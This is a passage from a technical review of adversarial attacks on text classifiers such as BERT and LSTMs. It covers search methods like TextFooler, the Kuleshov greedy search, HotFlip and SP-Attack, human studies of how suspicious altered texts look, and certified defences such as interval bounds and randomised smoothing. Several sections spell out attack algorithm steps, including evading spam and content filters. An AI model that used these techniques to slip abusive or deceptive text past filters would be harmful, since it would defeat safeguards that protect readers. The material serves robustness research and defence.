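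In texts with up to 40% of the words changed, Dyrmishi and colleagues found no relationship between the number of changed words and validity. In this study, at least, a smaller r would not have made the correct label more likely to stay the same. Larger changes did make the texts less clear and more suspicious.

### Fooling the similarity model

Most automatic constraints on meaning use a second model to score the similarity of x and x′. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that this model can also make mistakes. In his example, a classifier predicts whether a second sentence follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side". It correctly predicts that "Two men are sitting down" does. An attack changes that sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly predicts a contradiction. But the similarity model scores the change as acceptable,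 so a standard evaluation would attribute the similarity model's error to the classifier. Morris calls such cases second-order adversarial examples.

To see how common they could be, he attacked similarity models directly. His search replaced at least three words with their opposites, used a language model to keep the result plausible, and looked for texts that the similarity model still accepted. A second search replaced words with synonyms and tried to fool an ordinary classifier. He then varied the minimum similarity and compared how many examples of each kind met it, using nine classifiers and samples of 100 texts.

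Morris summarised each comparison as a score between 0 and 1, which is higher when the similarity model lets through many synonym attacks before it lets through many antonym attacks. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns a whole text into one vector, scored between 0.38 and 0.73. BERTScore, which compares texts token by token, scored between 0.29 and 0.59, lower than the encoder in all nine cases. He found successful synonym attacks more than twice as often as successful antonym attacks, and took this as a sign that most published adversarial examples are real errors by the classifier.

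That inference is fairly weak, because no person checked whether the synonym swaps in his experiment kept the meaning, and the success rate of a deliberate antonym attack does not measure the share of invalid texts that an ordinary attack produces. Similarity also depends on the length of the text. Changing one word in a long review barely lowers its similarity to the original, even if that word is "great", so TextFooler compares only a window of 15 words around each change.

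A similarity filter may also be less reliable during a search. The search tries many candidates and keeps those that change the classifier's label. Candidates that really change the sentiment are especially likely to do this, so the ones the filter wrongly accepts are likely to end up among the results. A filter that judges 95% of random edits correctly could be right much less often about the edits the search keeps.

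### Whether readers may notice

Some researchers require not only that the label stay the same but also that people not easily notice an adversarial text. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls this second condition necessary and explains that researchers enforce it with automatic measures because human judgments are slow and expensive. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) traces the condition to early work on images and says that it is hard to measure in text. Like *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences, it instead limits a proxy distance between x and x′.

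The practical argument for this view is that many deceptive texts must get past a filter and then convince a person. A phishing email full of odd wording may reach the inbox but fail to convince its reader. Zhang and colleagues add in their survey of attacks on text that grammar checkers and readers easily spot invalid words. They accept such perturbations for making a model more robust, but not as practical attacks.

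Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, disagree. They argue that researchers have mixed up several uses of adversarial texts, such as explaining models, producing extra training data and exposing security problems. They want security research to use security tasks and judge attacks by real attackers' goals. Someone who wants to get abuse past a content filter needs the message to stay abusive, and loses nothing if readers notice the strange spelling. Chen, Gao and colleagues collected a set of security datasets, Advbench, and built a simple attack from rules of thumb. They report that it succeeded more often than published attacks, was more efficient and better preserved the harmful meaning, and that a leading defence could not protect against it.

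Both sides accept the fourth condition because both need x′ to keep the original message. They disagree about whether x′ must meet an additional constraint, and the answer depends on who reads the text and what the attacker wants from that reader.

"Imperceptible" is also a poor name for that constraint. Unless the change uses invisible or identical-looking characters, anyone who sees x and x′ side by side can find the difference. A reader normally sees only x′ and can at most suspect that something is wrong with it. Morris and colleagues' non-suspicion constraint concerns this suspicion.

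### How suspicious altered texts look

Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants suspected alteration in 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals. When they thought a text was altered, they identified about 45% of the changed words. But their yes-or-no answers don't distinguish slight doubt from certainty. A dropped letter also looks much less like a machine's work than a string of strange synonyms does.

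Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, had participants rate sentences on a scale from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text and no computer altered it) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). They collected scores for 603 original film-review sentences and 2,412 versions altered by TextFooler, BAE, the Alzantot attack and Pruthi, a character-level attack that imitates typing errors. No participant saw two versions of the same sentence within a batch.

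The average suspicion score was 2.05 for original sentences and 2.42 for altered ones. Sentences altered by the Alzantot attack (2.23) and TextFooler (2.24) fell just short of a statistically significant difference from the originals, while those altered by Pruthi (2.55) and BAE (2.68) were clearly more suspicious. Participants gave a score of 4 or 5 to 27% of the altered sentences and 17% of the originals.

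These numbers show far less suspicion than the earlier 60%. Tonni and colleagues get closer to that figure by counting every score above 1 as suspicion, which makes 71% of altered sentences suspicious. But the same rule makes 61% of the originals suspicious, roughly three times the rate Dyrmishi and colleagues found, so it does not really reconcile the studies. The studies also differ on BAE, which was one of the less suspicious attacks in 2023 and the most suspicious in 2025. Tonni and colleagues could not explain the reversal.

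One difficulty is that people disagree. Three participants scored each of 315 sentences, and they were unanimous on only 43. Expectations also affect the scores. When the researchers told a new group that most sentences were altered, the average score rose from 2.35 to 2.60, although the order of the attacks stayed the same.

The eleven automatic measures of overlap and similarity that Tonni and colleagues tried barely predicted human suspicion. The strongest had a correlation of only −0.14 with the human scores. They also asked GPT-4 to score sentences on the same scale. Its scores helped as one input to a larger predictor, but on their own they were better at separating altered from unaltered text than at matching human suspicion. The best predictor reached a correlation of 0.52. This was an early version of GPT-4, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models could predict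 suspicion.

Tonni and colleagues then added the suspicion predictor to TextFooler as a constraint and compared 23 of TextFooler's more suspicious texts with new versions. In 18 cases, most of the five judges found the new version more human-like. The sample is small. The constraint also brings back the problem Morris described, because a search can exploit the predictor's mistakes too.

### Whether a high threshold helps

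Raising τ may not improve validity, even though it removes borderline cases. A threshold of 0.9 would exclude Henderson and colleagues' "cheesy" review, for example, whose new label had a probability of 0.66.

The confidence threshold depends only on the classifier's output, which gives no separate information about y′, the correct label of the edited text. A high threshold may favour edits that change the correct label, because a good classifier should be confident when a review really has become negative. Suppose an attack changes the classifier's label for 100 texts, of which 80 are valid and 20 have a new correct label. If confidence in the new label reaches a threshold of 0.9 for 10% of the valid texts and 60% of the others, 8 valid and 12 invalid texts pass, and the share of valid texts falls from 80% to 40%.

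Morris and colleagues printed ten randomly chosen attempts by TextFooler on short film reviews. Nine changed the classifier's label. In eight of those, the new label had a probability between 0.50 and 0.87, which would not meet a threshold of τ = 0.9. The ninth changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable", which moved the classifier from "negative" to "positive" with a probability of 0.998. "Just memorable" could mean "barely memorable", but a reader could also take it as praise, in which case "positive" is the correct label.

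Some of the eight excluded texts look invalid too. One attack changed "beautifully articulated portrayals" to "terribly jointed portrayals", and the model labeled the result "negative" with a probability of only 0.60. Nine texts are too few to settle the matter, especially since TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, whatever the confidence. Valid examples with confidence above 0.9 do exist. In one from Ebrahimi and colleagues, the misspelling "mooP" changed a news item's predicted label from world to technology, though hardly any reader would think the topic had changed.

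Dyrmishi and colleagues report validity by attack and by the number of changed words, but not by the classifier's confidence. To test how validity varies with confidence, researchers could ask people to label altered texts without seeing the original or the classifier's output, then compare the share of valid texts at different values of pₜ(x′). The search for altered texts would have to continue after the classifier's label changes, because otherwise too few texts would have pₜ(x′) above 0.9 to compare.

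## Searching for a string that crosses the threshold

There are usually far too many permitted strings for an attacker to check them all, so attack programs try a small selection. Each program has a method for choosing the next string and a rule for when to stop. The stopping rule largely determines the model's confidence in the final wrong label.

Most attacks on text stop as soon as the label changes. The search in *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems*, the 2018 paper that limits how far the average word embedding may move, is an exception. The machine-learning conference ICLR rejected the paper, according to *Kuleshov et al 2018*, a set of course notes from Clarkson University. The search still became a common point of comparison, usually named after the paper's lead author, Kuleshov.

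### A greedy search with a threshold

The Kuleshov search needs a target class t and the probabilities that the classifier outputs. It starts from the original text and repeats four steps:

1. Stop if pₜ has reached τ, or if the share of replaced words has reached its limit.
2. For every word in the current text, list the N nearest words in a set of embeddings that places synonyms close together.
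3. Make a new text for each listed word, changing nothing else, and discard any text that breaks a constraint.
4. Run the classifier on the remaining texts and keep the one with the highest pₜ. If no texts remain, stop.

The search is greedy, so it always makes the best immediate substitution, even if a weaker one would lead to a better text one step later.

The researchers chose their settings (τ = 0.7, N = 15 and at most half the words replaced) by hand to balance attack strength against readability. With these settings, a 100-word review has up to 1,500 candidates in each round, and the search can run for 50 rounds. For a 20-word text, the search tries at most 3,000 of the about 10¹⁷ strings that the limit on replaced words allows.

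The table shows the results for spam filtering and for classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative. Naive Bayes is a simple linear classifier, an LSTM is a neural network that processes a text in order, and a convolutional network detects patterns in short stretches of text. For the random column, the researchers picked a candidate at random instead of choosing the best one.

| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy on original texts | After random substitutions | After greedy search |
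|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Naive Bayes | 97.1% | 97.7% | 15.1% |
| Spam | LSTM | 99.1% | 98.6% | 39.8% |
| Spam | Word-level convolutional | 99.7% | 99.6% | 64.5% |
| Yelp | Naive Bayes | 87.9% | 86.8% | 9.0% |
| Yelp | LSTM | 95.3% | 94.5% | 24.0% |
| Yelp | Word-level convolutional | 94.9% | 94.7% | 39.0% |
| Yelp | Character-level convolutional | 95.1% | 93.1% | 53.0% |

Replacing words with random synonyms barely reduced accuracy, so the larger drop came from the search's choice of words. But accuracy depends only on the predicted label, so a text counts as an error in the table even if the search ran out of permitted replacements when confidence in the wrong class was 0.6, below the threshold. The LSTM mislabelled 76% of the altered Yelp reviews, so at most 76% reached a confidence of 0.7 in the wrong class, and the share that reached 0.9 is unknown.

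The researchers also asked people to label 100 texts from each dataset, both in their original form and as altered to fool the LSTM. Five people judged each text. Their accuracy fell from 93% to 87% on Yelp and rose from 87% to 93% on spam. With only 100 texts, a six-point difference could easily be chance, but the result fits Dyrmishi and colleagues' later study, in which readers gave the intended label to this attack's texts almost as often as to unaltered ones.

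### How far past the threshold the examples went

The paper prints 13 altered texts for spam and sentiment. Twelve meet the threshold of 0.7, and ten meet a threshold of 0.9, including one listed at exactly 90%. The researchers picked these texts as illustrations, so the proportions may not hold for all their results.

One of the two texts that pass only at τ = 0.7 is the spam message that ended at 89% "not spam". Its margin is 2.09, and τ = 0.9 requires 2.20. Only one text, a job offer, fails even at 0.7. The search replaced dozens of its words and lowered its "spam" score from 98% to 68%, but the classifier still labels it correctly.

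In eight of the 13 examples, the wrong class has a probability that rounds to 100%. The search stops once this probability reaches 0.7, so the last substitution must have raised it by about 0.3 or more. A single substitution in text often changes the probability this much, so a search with a modest threshold can still return many very confident errors.

An example can have high confidence and still be invalid. In one restaurant review, the search changed "second worst" Thai food to "second largest", which removes a complaint. Another review praises an "amazing" burger and a "super sweet" manager, yet its original label in the paper is 97% negative. Either the labels are swapped in the paper or the classifier was wrong before the attack, in which case the review does not qualify as a starting point.

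The altered texts transferred only moderately to other models. In a separate test on Yelp, texts made to fool the LSTM reduced its accuracy to 17% but left the word-level convolutional network at 64% and the character-level one at 83%. The work on images suggests that a higher threshold would improve transfer, but the researchers tried only one value.

### The cost of each stopping rule

The following invented trace shows a greedy search on a message with two possible labels. Four substitutions raise the classifier's confidence in the target class from 0.02 to 0.93.

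| Words replaced | Probability of target class | Probability of original class | Margin of target over original | Criterion met for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 | −3.89 | none |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | −0.80 | original class below 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.20 | changed label |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.27 | target class at least 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 2.59 | target class at least 0.9 |

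Changing the label takes two substitutions, reaching a threshold of 0.7 takes three, and reaching 0.9 takes four. If the message had only six words and the search could replace at most half of them, it would reach 0.7 but not 0.9.

TextAttack, a widely used Python library that reimplements published attacks, applies the criterion in the second row. Its version of the Kuleshov search keeps the 15 neighbours, the limit of half the words and the threshold of 0.7. But it applies the threshold to the original class, so the attack succeeds once the probability of the correct label falls below 0.7. When a user sets such a threshold, the code for *untargeted classification* doesn't check whether the label has changed. On the invented message, TextAttack would report success after one substitution, while the classifier still gave the correct label a probability of 0.69.

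This is the same test as Foolbox's OriginalClassProbability and is much weaker than the rule in the 2018 paper. With two classes, a user could restore the original rule by setting the limit to 0.3, or require τ = 0.9 by setting it to 0.1. This doesn't work with more classes, because the original class can fall to 0.05 while two others have 0.50 and 0.45. TextAttack's targeted attacks have no threshold either, since they are complete when the target is the most probable class. Users of the library's Kuleshov attack should therefore check the labels of the results before counting them as errors.

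### TextFooler

TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed it for an attacker who can see the classifier's probabilities but not its internal workings. It saves time by deciding first which words to attack:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the probability of the correct class falls. If the deletion changes the label, add the rise in the new class's probability. The total is the word's importance.
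2. Take the most important word, skipping common words such as "the" and "when".
3. List up to 50 synonyms, and keep those that are the same part of speech and leave the sentence similar enough according to a sentence-similarity model.
4. If any of these substitutes changes the label, return the text most similar to the original and stop.
5. Otherwise, keep the substitute that lowers the probability of the correct class most, and go on to the next most important word.

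Step 4 can discard a string that passes a confidence threshold in favor of one that doesn't. Suppose one substitute gives the wrong label a probability of 0.55 and another gives it 0.96, but the first keeps the sentence slightly more similar to the original. TextFooler returns the first, and someone who later applied τ = 0.9 to the output would record a failure.

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset. The table covers film reviews (MR and IMDB), Yelp reviews and AG News, which contains news items on four topics. BERT is a language model trained on a large body of text before researchers adapt it to a task.

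| Dataset | Word-level convolutional, before and after | LSTM, before and after | BERT, before and after | Words changed (BERT) | Classifier queries per text (BERT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 78.0% → 2.8% | 80.7% → 3.1% | 86.0% → 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 89.2% → 0.0% | 89.8% → 0.3% | 90.9% → 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 93.8% → 1.1% | 96.0% → 2.1% | 97.0% → 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News | 91.5% → 1.5% | 91.3% → 3.8% | 94.2% → 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |

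TextFooler needs fewer queries because it tries the words in a fixed order. The average Yelp review in this test has 152 words, and a single round of the Kuleshov search could need 2,280 queries for a review of that length. TextFooler needed an average of 827 queries for its whole attack on BERT.

On Yelp, TextFooler reduced an LSTM's accuracy to 2.1%, while the Kuleshov search reduced another LSTM's to 24.0%. The gap may arise because TextFooler considers more synonyms for each word and has no fixed limit on the share of words replaced. The two groups also trained their own classifiers and used different constraints, and Morris and colleagues found that changing TextFooler's constraints alone can greatly change its success rate. The threshold of 0.7 probably doesn't explain the gap, since both figures depend only on the predicted labels.

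### Searches guided by gradients

HotFlip applies a flip with a promising gradient estimate, then repeats the process on the new text. Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted the method to whole words by adding constraints on meaning. The gradient estimates require access to the classifier's weights. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla text, separates such attacks from those that only send queries to the classifier, such as TextFooler.

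The loss keeps rising after the label changes, so this kind of search can easily continue towards τ = 0.9. But the estimates are rough for both whole words and characters.

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, therefore use the gradient only to decide what to test first. They replace one word with a mask, the blank that BERT learned to fill in during training, and compute the gradient at that position. For any word w, they then estimate

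ln p_y(text with w) ≈ ln p_y(text with mask) + g · (e_w − e_mask),

where g is the gradient of ln p_y at the mask, and e_w and e_mask are the embeddings of the word and the mask. A 43-word news item needs 43 gradient computations, one for each position. These give estimates for all 1.3 million ways of replacing one of its words with one of the 30,000 in the vocabulary. The program runs the classifier on the substitutions with the lowest estimates first and gives up after a set number of failures in a row.

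### Changing a single word

Xu and colleagues became interested in single words after looking at the results of other attacks. They ran three attacks on BERT classifiers and counted how many successful texts differed from the original by only one word. An attack succeeded if it changed the label and a sentence-similarity model scored the two texts above 0.8.

| Attack | Success rate, AG News | One-word share of successes, AG News | Success rate, MR | One-word share of successes, MR |
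|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 72.4% | 49.2% |
| BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 66.6% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% | 66.2% |
| SP-Attack | 82.7% | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |

SP-Attack, the paper's own method, never changes more than one word. It first uses gradients to find the 50 words that most often change the classifier's label. It then tries these words at every position in a text until it has found 50 successes or run out of options, and returns the success with the best combination of similarity and fluency. Some words work on many texts. For example, adding "online" repeatedly made the classifier label business news as technology.

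TextFooler found a one-word change for 36% of the film reviews it attacked (49.2% of 72.4%), while SP-Attack found one for 93.5%. Most reviews therefore had a suitable one-word change that TextFooler missed, partly because it tries only synonyms. Human judges thought that 93% of SP-Attack's film reviews kept their original label, compared with 69% of TextFooler's, even though swapping in unrelated words might be expected to change the correct label more often. On news, the figures were 87% and 80%.

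These results also count any changed label as a success. Some of the jumps in the Kuleshov examples suggest that a single word can raise a classifier's confidence past 0.9, but Xu and colleagues' success rates don't measure how often this happens.

### Recent attacks and their success rates

Papers published in 2025 and 2026 still report attacks that cause large drops in accuracy. Waghela, Sen and colleagues (2025) present DCP in *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation*. The method uses gradients to find important words and revises the text until BERT mislabels it. They report that DCP lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 7.4% on IMDB, from 95.6% to 4.05% on Yelp and from 94.2% to 6.7% on AG News, while changing between 2.7% and 8.6% of the words. An earlier method, BERT-Attack, lowered accuracy to 11.4%, 5.1% and 10.6% on the same datasets.

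Other recent work uses evolutionary search, which keeps a group of altered texts and combines the best of them, so it depends less on any single early choice than a greedy search does. Alzantot and colleagues reported a 97% success rate on sentiment analysis with such a search in 2018. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes a new evolutionary search, GAversary, and compares it with BAE and A2T on AG News.

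The next table compares these results with those of Jin and colleagues for TextFooler and those of Waghela and colleagues for DCP and an older attack, PWWS. All six rows are for word-level convolutional networks on AG News.

| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 91.5% | 1.5% | 15.2% |
| DCP | 90.56% | 48.25% | 15.25% |
| PWWS | 90.56% | 56.72% | 16.76% |
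| GAversary | 91.57% | 56.89% | 13.10% |
| BAE | 91.57% | 73.93% | 6.66% |
| A2T | 91.57% | 82.22% | 8.52% |

TextFooler and DCP changed almost the same share of words, but classifier accuracy was 1.5% after TextFooler and 48.25% after DCP. These results don't show that TextFooler is the better search, because the rows come from three papers with different constraints and separately trained networks. Success rates can differ widely even for the same attack. The accuracies that Jin and colleagues report for BERT on AG News imply that TextFooler fooled the classifier on about 87% of the texts BERT had labelled correctly. Xu and colleagues measured 65%, with an additional similarity requirement.

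Researchers also can't tell from published success rates which of two searches is stronger if the searches used different stopping rules. Suppose one search stops at a changed label and succeeds on 90% of texts, and another stops at τ = 0.9 and succeeds on 60%. The second may still be stronger, because the first may have left every text just past 0.5, so none would pass at 0.9. Testing the first search's saved texts at 0.9 would be unfair too, because that search stopped before trying to reach 0.9. A fair comparison needs the same classifier, constraints and query limit, and each search has to keep raising the probability of the wrong class until it runs out of options. Researchers could then report the share of texts that reach each value of τ.

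Some attackers can't follow such a rule. *PivotAttack* (2026) assumes that the attacker sees only the predicted label, not its probability, and calls this the most realistic setting. *LBA* (2026) makes the same assumption and also limits the number of queries. Both look for a changed label. A researcher who owns the classifier could check the confidence of the final text, but the attacker can't distinguish a confidence of 0.51 from 0.99, and so can't guide the search towards a threshold.

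The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. *SEP-Attack* (2026) prepares K altered texts on substitute models and counts a success if any of them fools the real classifier. If each text had a 30% chance of success and the chances were independent, at least one of five would succeed 83% of the time. The chances are probably not independent, because the texts are variants of one original, but a success rate for five attempts still can't be compared with a rate for one.

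The name of an attack may not identify the search it uses. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, replaced the usual version of BERT-Attack with a simpler one because the usual version can try 48 substitutes for each piece of a word. A word split into four pieces then has 48⁴ combinations, more than five million.

Tuck and Verma included only successful attacks when building their detector. They assume that adversarial examples lie near the boundary between classes, where predictions are unstable. A search that stops at the first changed label tends to produce such texts. Their detector was right more than 85% of the time, but it might do worse on texts that an attacker had kept changing until the classifier's confidence in the new label reached 0.9 or higher.

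### When a search finds nothing

When a search finds an adversarial string, anyone can run the classifier on it to confirm the result. If the search fails, such a string may still exist among those it didn't try. The failure may be due to the list of substitutes, the limit on replaced words, the number of queries or an unlucky early choice.

A small experiment on spam shows that a failed search can mean little. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on a public collection of text messages. The model labelled 98.75% of the test messages correctly. They then edited a few spam messages mildly in a fixed sequence, in which they replaced characters, as in "netw0rk cust0mer", added spaces and finally appended a harmless phrase such as "Thanks for your time."

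The probability of "spam" stayed high for most of the messages, and none went from "spam" to "not spam". The classifier had initially missed one spam message, giving it a spam probability near 0, but the character swaps unexpectedly raised that probability to nearly 1, correcting the error. When the researchers normalised the text before classification, the classifier missed the message again.

Hummel and colleagues don't claim that the classifier is robust. They tested a few short messages with edits chosen in advance, and didn't search for edits that would fool it. An LSTM with similar accuracy on ordinary spam dropped from 99.1% to 39.8% accuracy under the Kuleshov search. The model and messages were different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching, but it is a good reason not to conclude much from a few fixed edits.

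Xu and colleagues measured how much a search for one-word changes misses. They took about 1,000 training sentences from each of two datasets and tried every vocabulary word in every position, regardless of meaning. No position changed the label for 90.9% of the sentence-word pairs on AG News and 83.8% on film reviews. Their faster search, which stops after a run of failures, put these shares at 91.5% and 86.4%. Assuming it used the same sentences, it missed about 7% of the pairs that change the label on AG News and 16% on film reviews.

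The exhaustive check would show whether any one-word change reaches τ = 0.9 if the program also recorded the highest probability of a wrong class. The check took 12 minutes per news item on one graphics processor. A 43-word item has about 630,000 times as many two-word changes as one-word changes, so checking every two-word change at the same speed would take about 14 years.

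## Proving that no such string exists

A certificate reverses the task of a search. A search tries to find one permitted string that fools the classifier, and a certificate proves that there isn't one. For a text x that the classifier labels correctly, the proof can establish either of these statements:

- no permitted x′ receives a wrong label;
- no permitted x′ receives a wrong label with probability at least τ.

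A proof that the label never changes also rules out confident errors. A proof that rules out only confident errors is easier to obtain, because it allows strings that fall just across the boundary between classes. The text certificates described below all concern the label, but most can be extended to a confidence threshold with a little arithmetic.

The most direct proof is to run the classifier on every permitted string, as Xu and colleagues did for one-word changes. This settles both statements exactly, but it is practical only for small sets of strings. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) counted the strings for the text with the most permitted changes in each of their test sets, which included SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews.

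| Permitted changes | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, SST | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| Typos on neighbouring keys, SST | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| Typos on neighbouring keys, AG News | 722 | 260,282 | not feasible |

Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed any character, as well as insertions and deletions, so a single edit to a news item could produce up to 85,686 strings. A complete check took 15 to 29 seconds per item, and 16 to 20 minutes for each of the longer articles in a fake-news dataset. They did not attempt the check for two edits.

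A complete check, where possible, shows how much an attack can miss. The next table gives the accuracy of four character-level classifiers on SST with up to three typos, first against the HotFlip attack and then against every permitted string.

| Training | Unaltered text | HotFlip attack | Every permitted string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| With random typos added | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
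| Adversarial, using HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| With interval bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

For about half of all the test sentences, HotFlip found no string that changed the adversarially trained network's label, although a permitted one existed. In one example that HotFlip missed, changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" turned a negative prediction into a positive one. HotFlip therefore overstates the robustness of adversarial training, which looks slightly better than training with interval bounds when both are tested with this attack.

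### Interval bounds over word lists

When every word has its own list of substitutes, a text has far too many permitted versions to check them all. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed up to eight neighbours for each word and found a median of 10³¹ permitted versions per IMDB review. Their method requires the classifier's weights, the text and the lists. It computes lower and upper limits for every number inside the network that hold for all permitted versions at once.

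Suppose "good" may become "fine" or "nice", and the three words have the embeddings (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.1). The smallest box around them runs from 0.6 to 0.9 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.5 in the second. If the next layer computes twice the first coordinate minus the second, its value lies between 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7 and 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7. The program uses these limits to compute limits for the layer after that, and continues layer by layer up to the logits.

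The largest value that any of the three words produces is 1.6. The limit of 1.7 comes from a corner of the box that matches no word. This slack doesn't invalidate the proof, since the true values always lie inside the limits, but it accumulates from layer to layer and can make certification fail for a robust text.

Write ℓᵢ and uᵢ for the final limits on the logit of class i. The label can't change if ℓ_y is greater than uₜ for every wrong class t. For a threshold, the probability of t is highest when its own logit is at the upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits:

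pₜ(x′) ≤ exp(uₜ) / (exp(uₜ) + sum of exp(ℓⱼ) over all j ≠ t).

If the right-hand side is below τ for every wrong class, no permitted string meets the definition. Jia and colleagues derive this formula for softmax steps inside a network and report certificates only for the label. Suppose y has a logit between 1.0 and 3.0, t has one between 0.5 and 2.0, and there are no other classes. The ranges overlap, so the label might change. But pₜ can be at most about 0.73, so no permitted string meets the definition at τ = 0.9.

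A different construction is needed if the attacker may change any symbol but only a few of them, because a box around all the permitted strings would also include strings in which every symbol has changed. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues represent the original text and every version with one substitution as points in embedding space. To allow r substitutions, they move each altered point r times as far from the original and take the region these points span. A text with r substitutions is the average of the r stretched points for its individual substitutions, so it lies inside the region. After the first layer, the method uses ordinary interval bounds.

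These bounds can certify almost nothing about an ordinarily trained network. For Jia and colleagues' convolutional network on IMDB, a genetic search left 7.9% of reviews correctly labelled, but interval bounds could certify only 0.1%. Adding random substitutions to the training data raised the share that survived the search to 35.2%, but the certified share to only 0.3%. Jia and colleagues therefore trained the network to minimise the upper limit on its loss, gradually enlarging the boxes from a single point to full size. The certified share rose to 74.2%, and the genetic search left 75.0% correctly labelled. The true share of robust reviews must lie between these two numbers, so the certificate is nearly exact for this network. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the search took over three hours.

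The training also used a learned layer to reshape the word embeddings so that each word and its substitutes fitted in a tighter box. Without this step, no convolutional network exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on the development data.

Network depth is the main obstacle to these proofs. *Achieving Verified Robustness* covers only shallow networks, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds gave no usable result on BERT because they widen exponentially with the number of layers. Its method, CISS, reached certified accuracies of 90.58% on Yelp and 76.45% on IMDB against word substitutions.

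### A limit on the effect of one edit

Interval bounds need inputs of a fixed length, but insertions and deletions change the length. Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid this problem with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Here, the constant is a number G such that one character edit moves the margin between y and a rival class t by at most G. If the margin starts at m, it is at least m − kG after k edits. The certificate covers m/G edits, rounded down, for the rival class with the smallest result.

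G is a product with one factor per layer, because each layer can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most a fixed amount:

- for the embeddings, the greatest length of any character's vector or, if larger, the greatest distance between two of them;
- for each convolutional layer, the sum of the norms of its filter matrices;
- for the last layer, the distance between the weight vectors of y and t.

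All of this comes from the weights, so certifying a text takes a single run of the classifier.

A confidence threshold extends the certificate. The following calculation is derived from the bound and the link between τ and the margin, and does not appear in the 2025 paper. Suppose the original margin is 3.0 and one edit moves it by at most 0.8. The probabilities are for two classes.

| Edits | Greatest possible margin of t over y | Greatest possible probability of t |
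|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 0.86 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 0.93 |

A changed label needs at least four edits. At τ = 0.9, the margin must also reach 2.20 in the other direction, a total shift of 5.20. Six edits can supply only 4.8, so an error at 0.9 needs at least seven. The text is therefore certified against any changed label for three edits and against confident errors for six. In general, the threshold version covers every k for which

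k · G < m + ln(τ / (1 − τ)).

This holds for any number of classes if it holds for each wrong class. Seven edits may not be enough to reach 0.9, since each edit may move the margin by much less than the limit.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained networks that divide each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant, which keeps G at 1 or below. By the formula, two edits can then shift a margin by at most 2. If the probabilities come from an ordinary softmax, a wrong label needs a margin of at least 2.20 to reach 0.9 confidence, so no correctly labelled text can be given one at that confidence within two edits. On AG News, certified accuracy at two edits would rise from 13.9% when only the label has to change to 74.8% when the wrong label must also reach τ = 0.9. The higher figure equals the share of texts the network labels correctly.

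The improvement is easy to get because the network is rarely confident even when it is right. About 61% of the news items have the correct label but no certificate at two edits, so their margins are below 2 and their confidence is below 0.89. An operator who rejected answers with confidence below 0.9 would reject all of these. The result also depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying them all by 10 would not change any label or label certificate, but at G = 10 the threshold would add only about a fifth of an edit to the limit.

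Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, apply a related idea to word substitutions in LSTM and convolutional networks. Their starting point is a matrix M that limits how fast each output can change with each input coordinate. They add a limit T on how fast those rates themselves can change. If δ is the difference between the embeddings of x and x′, each output i changes by at most

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|.

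Training penalises large entries in both M and T. However, M, as defined, limits the rates over the whole input region. So the first sum alone is a valid limit whenever the straight line from x to x′ stays inside that region, and adding the second sum can only loosen it. Any gain in robustness would have to come from the smoother networks that training produces.

### Votes over randomly altered copies

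Randomised smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs an ordinary "base" classifier on each, and returns the label with the most votes. It does not follow a change through the network. The certificate applies to this voting system, not to the base classifier.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, alter a sequence by deleting each element independently with probability β. Let v(x) be the share of copies that receive the label y. They prove that, for every x′ within r insertions, deletions and substitutions of x,

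v(x′) ≥ v(x) − 1 + βʳ.

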